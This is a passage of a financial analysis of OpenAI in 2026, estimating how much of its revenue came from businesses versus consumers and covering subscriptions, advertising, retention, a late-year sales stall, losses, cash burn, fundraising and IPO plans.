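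This version is more convincing than the 49% estimate because it fits both what OpenAI's executives said in the spring and what Friar said in November. If it is right, Friar rounded 93% growth in business revenue up to a doubling and a 52% business share down to a half. If the business share in the second quarter was above 40%, the third-quarter share was above 52%. For example, a second-quarter share of 43% gives a third-quarter share of 54%, with business revenue up by 88%.

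### The quarter as a whole and the pace by September

Friar may also have meant annualised revenue when she said that business revenue had doubled, since the documents OpenAI gave investors showed annualised business revenue growing by 107% over the quarter. But Eastmoney reported her as comparing one quarter with the previous one, which sounds more like booked revenue.

Her 20% growth figure for consumers cannot be on the same basis as the 107% for businesses. The documents showed total annualised revenue growing by 77%. If business revenue grew by 107% and consumer revenue by 20%, businesses would have supplied 66% of the total at the start of the quarter and 77% at the end. Nobody at OpenAI has claimed shares close to that high. The 20% is probably the growth in booked consumer revenue from one quarter to the next.

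OpenAI's executives often talk about the latest month. Quartz reported that on 29 July Friar told staff that July's annualised revenue had already exceeded the total for the second quarter. Taken literally, this compares a yearly figure with a quarterly one, so she may have meant that July had added more annualised revenue than the whole second quarter.

When business revenue is growing faster than consumer revenue, it makes up a larger share of total revenue in the last month of a quarter than over the whole quarter. OpenAI has not published monthly figures, so the ones below are invented, but they fit most of what it has told investors.

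| Billions of dollars | July | August | September | Whole quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business revenue | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Consumer revenue | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Total | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| Total, annualised | 30 | 40 | 50 | – |
| Business share | 44% | 48% | 52% | 49% |

In this example, the quarter's revenue is $10 billion, annualised revenue rises from $30 billion to $50 billion, and monthly business revenue doubles. Businesses supply about half of the quarter's revenue and slightly more than half of September's. Friar and Brockman could then both have been right in November, if Friar was describing the quarter and Brockman was describing the most recent months.

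For these figures to work, consumer revenue also has to grow quickly, from $1.4 billion a month to $2 billion. That fits what unnamed people told Mills in September, that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. Annualised consumer revenue rose by roughly $7.5 billion in 2025, from about three-quarters of $6 billion to 60% of $20 billion. In the example, it rises by $7.2 billion between July and September. Fast consumer growth would explain how business revenue could double while its share rose by only a few points.

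If Friar's even split instead described the pace at the end of September, businesses' share of revenue for the whole quarter was probably a little lower. Annualised business revenue would have been $25 billion at the end of the quarter and, given growth of 107%, about $12 billion at the start. If it rose steadily, business revenue over the three months would have been about $4.6 billion, or 46% of the quarter's $10 billion.

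The August claim fits neither version. Friar made it two weeks into August, so the latest full month she could have had figures for was July, when businesses supplied 44% of revenue in the example. If businesses had in fact supplied more than half in July, and their share then rose, they must also have supplied more than half of the quarter's revenue. "Half each" could be a rounded description of that only if their share was slightly above half.

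### Gross counting could explain the August claim

Friar may have included partners' sales in August and excluded them in November. The $40 billion in annualised revenue reported from the August meeting was probably a gross figure, since the investor documents later put July's annualised revenue at about $30 billion. The extra $10 billion would then be partners' sales, like the extra $20 billion in September.

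Nearly all of that would count as business revenue. In the monthly example, annualised business revenue was about $13 billion in July. Adding $10 billion brings it to $23 billion out of a total of $40 billion, or 58%. Friar's statement that businesses had overtaken consumers would then have been correct only under gross counting.

The effect is larger by September. If businesses supplied half of OpenAI's $50 billion in net annualised revenue, or $25 billion, adding $20 billion of partners' sales, all to businesses, would bring the business total to $45 billion out of $70 billion, or 64%. If $5 billion of the partners' sales were to consumers, the business share would be 57%.

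Gross counting would also make the shift since January look faster than it was. Friar told shareholders that the company had started the year at 60–40. Annualised revenue was then about $21 billion, probably a net figure because it fits OpenAI's audited accounts. If she compared a net share in January with a gross share in August, part of the increase in the business share came from the change in method.

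None of the reports of the August meeting includes the method she used, so this is a guess. It would explain why businesses were said to be ahead in August but level in November. The main alternative is that she used the same measure both times and businesses were slightly ahead each time.

### Which customers count as businesses

Brockman and Friar may also have defined business revenue differently from each other. With business revenue at $4.9 billion out of $10 billion, reclassifying just over $100 million of consumer revenue would put businesses ahead. About 1.7 million people on the $20-a-month Plus plan pay that much in a quarter. OpenAI has more than 100 million subscribers, so reclassifying fewer than 2% of them could change the answer.

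Advertising could have the same effect. The Next Web reported that advertising revenue was approaching $1 billion a year in August, or about $250 million a quarter. Sacra counts this as consumer revenue, although businesses pay it. If Friar did the same and Brockman counted it as business revenue, a business share of 49% by her count would be about 51.5% by his.

OpenAI cannot sort Codex revenue into consumer and business by product alone, because some people use Codex through a personal subscription and others through their employer's plan. Kitson reports that Brockman wants to combine Codex and ChatGPT more closely in one system that can carry out tasks by itself. A freelance programmer might then use a single subscription both to write code for clients and to plan a holiday.

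OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing its definition of business revenue and applying it to earlier quarters. Until it does, a change of two or three percentage points in the business share could come from new customers or from reclassifying existing ones.

### How far the figures support "more than half"

Businesses probably supplied between 49% and 54% of OpenAI's booked revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The lower figure uses Friar's growth rates as stated, and the higher ones give more weight to what executives said about the business share in the spring. By the end of September, businesses' share of monthly revenue was probably a little above half. Brockman's claim is therefore more likely right than wrong, but the margin above half is smaller than the rounding in the underlying figures.

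"The bulk" overstates businesses' share of the money OpenAI itself receives. It fits the gross figures better, since businesses account for nearly two-thirds of those, but they include sales from which OpenAI may receive nothing. The gross figures are therefore a better measure of who uses OpenAI's models than of who pays OpenAI.

Friar originally forecast that business and consumer revenue would be equal by the end of 2026. The exact share is disputed, but even the 49% estimate puts the two practically level one quarter early.

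The figures show much more clearly that most of the growth came from businesses. Friar's growth rates imply that businesses supplied $2.45 billion of the $3.3 billion increase between the second and third quarters, or about three-quarters. According to ifeng, third-quarter revenue was about 2.6 times that of the same quarter of 2025, which implies revenue of about $3.85 billion in that earlier quarter. If businesses supplied 30% of that, their payments more than quadrupled in a year, from about $1.2 billion to $4.9 billion, while consumer revenue nearly doubled.

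## Consumer revenue in 2026: subscriptions and advertising

Consumers' share of OpenAI's revenue fell from about 60% at the start of 2026 to roughly half in the third quarter, but consumer revenue kept growing. According to Eastmoney, Friar said on 10 November that it had risen by 20% in the third quarter, and that OpenAI had more than 100 million subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users.

### A smaller share but a larger sum

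Consumer revenue rose more than 40%, from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to between $4.8 billion and $5.1 billion in the third. It has therefore fallen only as a share of OpenAI's total revenue. A 10% drop in consumer revenue would have reduced total revenue by about $340 million, or 6%, in the first quarter and by about $500 million, or 5%, in the third.

OpenAI can rely less on consumers without relying less on subscriptions, because employers that buy ChatGPT Business or Enterprise seats are subscribers too. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its business revenue comes from fixed fees. Fixed fees probably make up a smaller share of total revenue than they did a year ago, because Codex and the API charge largely by use.

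A Reuters summary said that consumer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded that of all 2025, which cannot be true of booked revenue. If consumers supplied 60% to 70% of the $13.07 billion OpenAI booked in 2025, they paid $7.8 billion to $9.1 billion that year, far more than in the third quarter of 2026. The summary may have misstated an earlier report that OpenAI *added* more consumer revenue in the quarter than in all of 2025. Consumer revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was more than $12 billion, which did exceed consumer revenue for all of 2025.

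### Who pays, and how much

In January 2026 individuals could choose between Go, Plus and a single $200 Pro plan. OpenAI has since added a cheaper Pro plan and a more expensive one. The table lists US prices as of 10 October, from CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing* (2026).

| Plan | Monthly price | Advertisements | What the customer gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $0 | Yes | Limited use |
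| Go | $8 | Yes | More messages, file uploads and images |
| Plus | $20 | No | More capable models and Codex |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | No | Much more use; the $500 plan also has the fastest versions of the top models |

OpenAI launched Go in India in August 2025 as a low-cost plan. It expanded the plan to 170 more countries and then, in January 2026, to every country where it offers ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*, 2026). OpenAI called Go its fastest-growing plan. OpenAI sets local prices in some countries, so a new Go subscriber may bring in less than $8 a month.

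About one in twelve ChatGPT users pays, if there are 100 million subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users. 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, cites a similar estimate of 8.5% from The Information, which put paying users at nearly 100 million, up 22 million in the quarter. The proportion was about 5% a year earlier.

The estimate is rough because the two counts may cover different people and dates. Some subscribers do not open ChatGPT in a given week. "Paying users" may also include people whose employers pay, and OpenAI already had more than 9 million such users in February. Leaving out 9 million would lower the proportion to about 7.6%. The number of weekly users was also rising quickly. It had been 1 billion two months before OpenAI's consumer product lead, Adam Fry, gave the 1.2 billion figure on 2 November, according to Sacra. The proportion would be 10% if there were 100 million subscribers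 and 1 billion weekly users.

Subscriber numbers have grown faster than consumer revenue. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February and about 100 million by the autumn, while quarterly consumer revenue rose by less than half. The average subscriber paid at most about $23 a month in the first quarter. The third-quarter average was about $18, after subtracting estimated advertising revenue. Growth in the cheaper Go plan probably explains much of the fall, though the third-quarter average would be higher if the 100 million includes workplace users.

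OpenAI does not publish the number of subscribers on each plan, but a hypothetical example shows how a few expensive subscriptions can raise the average payment. If 50 people pay $8 for Go, 45 pay $20 for Plus and five pay $100 for Pro, the average is $18. The five Pro subscribers pay $500 in total, more than the $400 from the 50 Go subscribers.

### How OpenAI sells advertisements

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. It shows them to adults on the Free and Go plans, and Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer daily messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort", as Landymore (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

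The ads are labeled as sponsored and appear separately from ChatGPT's answers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that during the test it chose ads by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. If several advertisers fit, the most relevant ad appears first. OpenAI keeps ads away from topics such as health and politics, and says that advertisers cannot read conversations or influence the answers.

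Early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 to a trial, Sacra reports. In April OpenAI began charging for some ads by the click, regardless of how many people saw them, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. In May it opened a self-service system with no minimum, which brought in smaller companies. By late August most campaigns used pay-per-click or bidding aimed at a result, such as a sale, Axios (2026) reported.

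Annualised advertising revenue passed $100 million in less than two months and reached $1 billion by 31 August, when OpenAI announced the figure in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI then had tens of thousands of advertisers and offered ads in more than 40 countries. It has not announced a newer figure, and Landymore was still citing the August figure on 12 November. According to Sacra, The Information reported in November that OpenAI had signed deals with two advertising technology companies, Magnite and PubMatic, to help fill unsold ad space.

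Mills reported in April that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. EMARKETER thought the August figure brought the 2026 target closer. That is reasonable if the target is an annualised pace at the end of December, but $2.5 billion of booked revenue looks out of reach. If the annualised pace rose steadily from $100 million in early April to $1 billion at the end of August, OpenAI had earned less than $250 million from ads by then and would need more than $2.2 billion in the last four months of the year, an average annualised pace of almost $7 billion.

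The 2030 forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, which implies revenue of about $36 a year from each. In August, annualised advertising revenue was only about $1 per free weekly user. An American who moves from the free plan to Go pays $96 a year and still sees ads.

OpenAI has not said whether it counts advertising as consumer revenue. Its August announcement listed advertising separately from consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and the API. 孙 and Sacra both count it as consumer revenue. Friar's "half each" split has only two categories, so she either included advertising in one of them or left it out. If she included it, consumer revenue seems the more natural place. At $1 billion a year, advertising would make up about 5% of consumer revenue, so nearly all of it still comes from subscriptions.

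### Whether personal use leads employers to buy

OpenAI has long argued that it can sell ChatGPT more easily to employers whose staff already know it from home. Its first detailed public study of ChatGPT use offers some indirect support. Sacra notes that 73% of chats in the study were unrelated to work, so about a quarter may have been work-related. An employer that sees its staff already using personal accounts has a reason to buy a version it can control.

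Far more businesses on Ramp also paid for OpenAI than for Anthropic in late 2025, as one would expect if familiarity helped. But OpenAI had been selling to businesses for longer, and Anthropic overtook it within months despite having a much smaller consumer audience, so consumer popularity is clearly not necessary for selling to businesses. It probably matters more for ordinary ChatGPT seats, which whole workforces use, than for the API or coding agents, where engineers can compare results and cost.

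Using an AI product at work may also lead people to pay for it themselves. The number of consumers paying for Claude increased by about 75% between January and June 2026, according to TNW's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), which cites card data on 28 million Americans. Anthropic's business sales were growing rapidly at the same time, and some of the new subscribers may have first used Claude at work. The card data cannot confirm this because they do not include people's reasons for subscribing.

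To measure the effect, OpenAI could publish how many new workplace customers already had employees with personal accounts, and whether those companies bought more than similar companies whose employees had none. It would also have to subtract the personal subscriptions that employees cancel once their employer pays.

### How long consumers stay

The best evidence on cancellations comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a study of American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, 2.9% of the consumers in its data paid at least one of the four companies. This is compatible with one in twelve ChatGPT users paying, because the study's share includes cardholders who never use a chatbot.

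Of the people who started paying OpenAI, 77% were still paying a month later and about 45% a year later, according to IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026). OpenAI did better than the other three AI companies, but Netflix and Spotify each kept nearly 70% of subscribers for a year. If OpenAI lost 55% of its 100 million subscribers every year, it would need 55 million new or returning subscribers a year to stay level. The actual number is probably lower, because many people leave in the first month and those who remain are more likely to stay.

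Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*, which also uses card data, reports much higher retention, with 89% of ChatGPT's paying customers remaining after one quarter and 74% after three. Egan and colleagues found a bigger loss after one month than Earnest Analytics found after three months, so they must have studied different groups of customers or defined a continuing customer differently. Earnest Analytics' figures are undated and may describe earlier subscribers, who were perhaps keener.

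The lower estimate also has limits, which Nordqvist (2026) describes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. The data end in April, before the third quarter's rush of new subscribers, and cover only the United States. The main analysis uses only months in which a person made at least 20 card transactions, which reduced the sample from 174 million consumers to 82 million. Someone who starts paying by another method may look like a lost customer. One of the researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data, though he says Fiserv did not direct the work.

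Egan and colleagues also estimated that a 10% price increase would drive away 46% of a supplier's paying users, according to IT之家, presumably if competitors kept their prices the same. The supplier's subscription revenue would fall by about 41%, since the remaining 54% of customers would pay 110% of the old price. The estimate comes from a model of the market, and real customers might be less sensitive. Still, it suggests that OpenAI would struggle to increase consumer revenue by charging more for Plus. Adding subscribers, selling expensive plans to heavy users and advertising are all more promising.

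### How easily consumers and companies switch

Consumers can usually cancel at the end of a month, and competitors' new models give them a reason to. IT之家 reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to that company or renewed with it rose by about 25% that month. OpenAI released two major models in the third quarter, so some of the subscribers it gained may leave when a competitor releases a major model of its own.

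By contrast, a paper from the University of Maryland's Smith School, which used app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, linked big product launches to growth in the whole market and found little sign that the leading assistants took users from one another. Both findings could be right, because adding another free app costs nothing, while someone who pays $20 a month for one assistant has a reason to drop it before paying for a second. Some people pay for several, and between 31% and 48% of other AI brands' customers also use OpenAI, according to Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*. But Egan and colleagues found that paying for more than one service had become less common.

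A large company usually takes longer to bring in a new supplier. Nordqvist notes that it has to consider security, administrative controls and staff training. Business software companies typically keep far more of their income from one year to the next. In one survey, the median firm retained 91% of its annual revenue from existing customers in 2025, excluding extra purchases (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). OpenAI has not published an equivalent figure, and its usage-based sales may be less stable than ordinary software contracts.

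Developers with access to several suppliers can switch quickly. OpenRouter lets them use many companies' models through one account. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) tracks new accounts there and finds that only 12.8% of those that started using Anthropic's models were still using them in the twelfth week. No other supplier, including OpenAI, kept a larger share. OpenRouter attracts people who want to try different models, and many of the accounts may have been brief experiments, so companies with their own contracts probably switch less. The many businesses that already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic are more like OpenRouter's developers, because they can switch without approving a new supplier.

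## October to December 2026: sales stall while losses continue

OpenAI's revenue stopped growing soon after its best quarter. On 3 December 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people, reported that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. According to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), one of those people said this was about 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast for the quarter. Neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected.

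OpenAI will still book more revenue in the fourth quarter than in the third unless sales drop sharply in December. Three months at an annual pace of $50 billion would bring in $12.5 billion, 25% more than the third quarter's $10 billion. But if sales then stayed flat, revenue in the first quarter of 2027 would be no higher than in the fourth quarter.

### GPT-6.2 and other explanations

The *Journal*'s sources mostly blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2, the model family OpenAI introduced in November. Forlini notes that several early testers publicly said they disliked it. One "genuinely hated" parts of it and did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, although he was very impressed by how well it operated a computer. Businesses spend more on AI for coding than for any other use, so a poor reputation among programmers could cost OpenAI more than a poor reputation among casual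 ChatGPT users.

The reactions of a handful of early testers are weak evidence of how the average customer reacted. GPT-6.2 was also released in November, so it cannot have held back sales in October. More likely, growth had already slowed and OpenAI was counting on GPT-6.2 to restart it.

Lower prices may have contributed to the stall. GPT-6.1 Sol cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, so businesses could have given OpenAI's models much more work in October and November without paying more. OpenAI has not published usage figures that would confirm this.

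New competing models came out too late to explain much of the stall, but they could affect December sales. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model, released in late November, was already gaining share on OpenRouter. Amazon released an open model, Ergo, in the first days of December.

OpenAI's reply did not include a newer revenue figure. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report in which a spokesperson said that the company was still in the very early stages of realising the technology's economic potential, that advertising was growing rapidly, and that cybersecurity was opening up new business. OpenAI also told *Fortune* that its annualised business revenue had doubled in the third quarter, which is compatible with the *Journal*'s report because that quarter ended just before the stall began.

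The claim about advertising has better support. 박 reports that annualised advertising revenue had reached $3 billion, up from $1 billion at the end of August. If the $50 billion total includes advertising, revenue from everything else may have fallen slightly since September, but the change would be too small to distinguish from rounding.

### How far OpenAI was behind its targets

If $50 billion was about 20% below the internal forecast, the forecast was about $62 billion. In October, OpenAI's investor documents had reportedly set a higher goal of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. The $70 billion that the press had reported for September was a different figure that included partners' sales. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Trails Internal Year-End Revenue-Growth Target as 2026 Nears* (2026) also distinguishes the quarter's shortfall from the earlier year-end target.

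The $62 billion may have been a milestone on the way to $70 billion. Growth at a steady monthly rate from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have taken annualised revenue to about $62.6 billion by the end of November. If $62 billion was instead the forecast for the end of December, OpenAI's internal forecast was lower than the one it had given investors.

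Either target would be hard to reach in the one month left. Annualised revenue would have to rise by about 24% in December to reach $62 billion and by 40% to reach $70 billion, compared with an average rise of 21% a month in the third quarter.

OpenAI's forecast for booked revenue looks much safer. 杨 (2026), summarising a report by The Information in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, says the company recently told investors to expect about $35 billion for 2026, including almost $13 billion in the fourth quarter. OpenAI took in about $22.4 billion in the first nine months. If sales stay flat, it will take in another $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, for a total of $34.9 billion. OpenAI therefore needs almost no growth after September to meet the forecast, even though the forecast is about 16% higher than an earlier one.

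OpenAI has a far more ambitious forecast for 2027, when it expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. If annualised revenue starts the year at $50 billion and rises by the same dollar amount each month, it has to reach around $160 billion by the end of the year to meet that forecast. Each month without growth makes the rise required in the remaining months steeper.

### Losses in the second and third quarters

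OpenAI's loss grew in the third quarter even though revenue rose by almost half. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the adjusted figures, which come from documents seen by the *Journal*. The adjusted operating loss excludes share-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to JRJ.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
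| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted loss as a share of revenue | 150% | 109% |
| Share-based pay | About $2.2 billion (implied) | $2.6 billion |
| Operating loss including share-based pay | $12.3 billion | $13.5 billion |

The second-quarter figure for share-based pay is the difference between two reported losses, so it could include other costs. The *Financial Times* separately reported the total of $13.5 billion for the third quarter.

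OpenAI says its margin improved, and it did, from a loss of 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third. The dollar loss still rose because costs grew by more than revenue. Excluding share-based pay, OpenAI spent about $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third. Spending rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so OpenAI spent an extra $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue.

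At that rate, OpenAI would not make a profit at any level of sales. Doubling quarterly revenue to $20 billion would reduce the adjusted loss to about 67% of revenue but increase it in dollars to about $13.3 billion. The rate will probably change, since two quarters are a short record and much of the spending pays for future models.

Share-based pay uses no cash, but it is a cost to shareholders because each new share given to an employee leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Investors comparing OpenAI with a listed company will usually want to see its losses with and without share-based pay.

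### Why more business revenue need not mean profit

OpenAI has not published what it costs to serve business customers or consumers, so outsiders cannot tell which group is more profitable, though the way each pays gives some indication.

A subscriber who pays $20 a month and asks three questions costs OpenAI very little, so most of the fee is left to help pay for subscribers who run long tasks every day and may cost more than $20 each. Customers who pay by use do not produce this surplus, because a company that barely uses the API pays almost nothing. OpenAI still makes money on each API request as long as the price covers the computing, though its price cuts since July have probably reduced that margin.

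Many of OpenAI's other costs do not depend on how much businesses buy. About 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying, and OpenAI has to pay to run the models that answer them. It also has to train new models before anyone can buy them.

Anthropic shows that a company that sells mainly to businesses can come close to covering its costs. Its adjusted margin of 15% in the third quarter implies costs of around $14.4 billion. OpenAI spent roughly $6.5 billion more and took in $7 billion less. The difference in spending was actually larger, because Anthropic counts the cloud companies' share of sales as a cost, while OpenAI leaves most of that share out of its own costs. OpenAI's losses therefore have more to do with its other spending than with who its customers are.

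Computing contracts can hurt profits whether sales are higher or lower than planned. OpenAI's margins fell in 2025 because it had to buy more expensive computing power at the last minute, the technology writer Zitron notes in *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*, citing The Information. Anthropic had the same problem in the third quarter of 2026. When sales are too low, a company may have to pay for reserved computers that its customers do not need. If OpenAI had ordered enough computing for annualised revenue of $62 billion, its sales at the end of November were about $1 billion a month too low to pay for it. It could use some of the spare capacity to train models, but that would bring in no money until later.

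### How quickly OpenAI is using its cash

A company's cash burn can be much larger or smaller than its loss. When OpenAI buys a chip for its own data centre, it spends the cash at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. If an employer pays for a year of ChatGPT in advance, OpenAI receives the cash months before it can count all of it as revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash, while its operating loss was $9.3 billion.

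OpenAI's cash burn then accelerated. The company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Most of the figures below come from 杨. The five-year total is from a July investor presentation that Dina (2026) cites in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

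| Period | Cash burn |
| --- | --- |
| 2025 | $8 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $3.7 billion |
| 2026, as forecast in February | $25 billion |
| 2026, latest forecast | $45 billion |
| 2027, latest forecast | $40 billion |
| 2026–2030 in total, as forecast in July | $278 billion |

A cash burn of $45 billion for the year would mean an average of almost $14 billion in each of the last three quarters, nearly four times as much as in the first. Since earlier in the year, OpenAI had raised its forecast for 2026 cash burn by $20 billion, but its revenue forecast by only about $5 billion.

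Most of the cash goes on computing power and hardware. 杨 reports that earlier in the year OpenAI put the total cost of its computing contracts through 2030 at about $750 billion, 21 times its expected revenue for 2026. OpenAI is also developing its own AI chip, code-named Jalapeno, and a consumer device. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* likewise attributes the five-year cash-burn forecast to the computing capacity OpenAI needs to train and run its models.

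OpenAI can afford these losses for now. It had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 박, and a person familiar with its finances gave *Fortune* the same figure. 杨 says only that it had more than $100 billion. If OpenAI had $130 billion and burns about $14 billion in the fourth quarter, it will start 2027 with $116 billion and end it with $76 billion.

Subtracting the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 from the five-year total of $278 billion leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030. OpenAI would have $76 billion left to cover that, so it would need another $117 billion from investors or lenders. This estimate combines forecasts made at different times, and OpenAI may have changed the five-year total since July.

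### The $20 billion funding round

In September, six months after announcing a $122 billion round, OpenAI began trying to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that too few investors were interested and that OpenAI lowered its target to as much as $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The lower target became public on 30 October, more than a month before the *Journal* reported the stall, so investors had doubts before that report.

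By 1 December OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to commit the rest. A financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. The adviser saw only one part of the market, but the extended deadline also suggests weak demand.

For OpenAI, $20 billion is a small amount. It would last a little over five months at the 2026 rate of cash burn, and investors would receive less than 2% of the company in return. The difficulty of raising it matters mainly because OpenAI expects to need far more money later in the decade.

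Investors also had an alternative in Anthropic, which had more revenue, much smaller losses and shares that anyone could buy on the Nasdaq. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was only about 17% below the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic had listed. According to Dina, an investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that their valuations should not be within 20% of each other.

Two other investors said that OpenAI might have to go public valued at less than $1.25 trillion unless opinion of AI companies improved quickly. That possibility makes the current round harder to sell, since anyone who expects a lower price in a few months has a reason to wait. OpenAI also plans to borrow, but its loans are more expensive because the main credit rating agencies have not rated it.

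### Plans for an IPO in 2027

OpenAI now aims to list in the first half of 2027, Faisal reports. Friar told staff in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to The Next Web. The *Guardian* says OpenAI decided against an IPO in 2026 because of safety concerns about AI.

OpenAI's finances gave it another reason to delay listing. According to Zitron, Friar had said that the company was not ready to list in 2026, partly because of its spending commitments. He reports that she was also unsure revenue would grow fast enough to support them. According to OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*, after OpenAI missed its own targets for revenue and new users, she told other leaders she was worried about paying for future computing contracts. The autumn stall in sales made that concern more pressing.

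The Next Web reports that some of OpenAI's backers were also worried about the number of senior people leaving. Brockman told CNBC that the turnover was not "actually that atypical".

Stock markets reacted on 4 December, when South Korea's Kospi index fell by 5.2% and Japan's Nikkei by 2.7%. In the United States, Nvidia fell by 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, by 12%. OpenAI was only one cause of the falls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also faced hostile questions at a Senate hearing the day before. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat, so investors appear to have been more worried about suppliers of computing power than about OpenAI's main competitor.

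An IPO would give OpenAI access to many more investors, but the company would also have to explain a weak quarter in public. If it lists in the first half of 2027, its results for the fourth quarter of 2026 will be among the most recent that buyers see.

### Brockman's memo on revenue

On the day the *Journal*'s report appeared, Brockman told staff in a memo that OpenAI's most important measure would now be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. Bloomberg obtained the memo, and *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report. Brockman must have written at least some of the memo before the *Journal*'s report came out, but he would have known how sales were going.

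Time-discounted revenue is the present value of revenue that OpenAI expects to receive later, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026) explains. Revenue *R* that arrives in *t* years is worth *R* ÷ (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> today, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. OpenAI's rate is not public. The table compares two imaginary projects at two possible rates.

| Project | Value at 20% a year | Value at 50% a year |
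| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million in six months | $91 million | $82 million |
| $150 million in two years | $104 million | $67 million |

The slower project is worth more at a discount rate of 20%, but at 50% the faster one is worth more, even though it brings in a third less money. The choice of rate therefore determines how long OpenAI will be willing to wait for returns. Brockman seems to favour speed. He wrote that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for about six months.

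Brockman called weekly users a proxy metric because they need "a second step to turn into revenue". For someone on the free plan, that step is subscribing or seeing an advertisement. He wrote that employees should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. OpenAI still plans to increase its number of weekly users, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg.

The change favours customers who can pay, including businesses. According to *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026), Brockman wrote that OpenAI would sometimes build new features for these customers before it could offer them to everyone. OpenAI had already done this with Dots, which it sold first to people on its more expensive plans. The free and cheap plans will remain.

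Brockman's main reason was the IPO. A listed company's results attract more scrutiny, and he thought some of that pressure would make OpenAI more disciplined. He also tied revenue to efficiency, since models that need less computing let OpenAI serve more paying customers with the same computers. This argument works best when customers want more than OpenAI can supply. If demand is the limit, as the flat sales suggest, greater efficiency saves money but raises revenue only if OpenAI also lowers its prices and customers buy more in response.

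The measure also leaves out costs. A $10 million contract counts the same whether it costs $4 million or $12 million to serve. This is a serious omission for a company that loses more than a dollar on each dollar of sales, though managers may well track costs separately.

### Research and safety

Brockman protected some long-term research. According to *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI will keep investing in AI drug development and in its most advanced reasoning models, which Brockman called "the most important foundation of two-year revenue". Researchers whose work could lead to a better general model therefore have a strong case for funding, while projects further from OpenAI's main products may be less secure. JRJ, citing The Information, reports that the company had already put more money into Codex and dropped several other projects,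 including a video app.

Brockman told staff to resist any commercial pressure that got in the way of OpenAI's mission, which the company describes as making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. The published extracts contain no guidance on how a manager should decide when revenue conflicts with that mission.

In November, before the memo, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* had already linked Brockman's commercial push to a "showdown" over AI safety. It also reported that he had called Dresser in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending, although she described leaving as her own decision.

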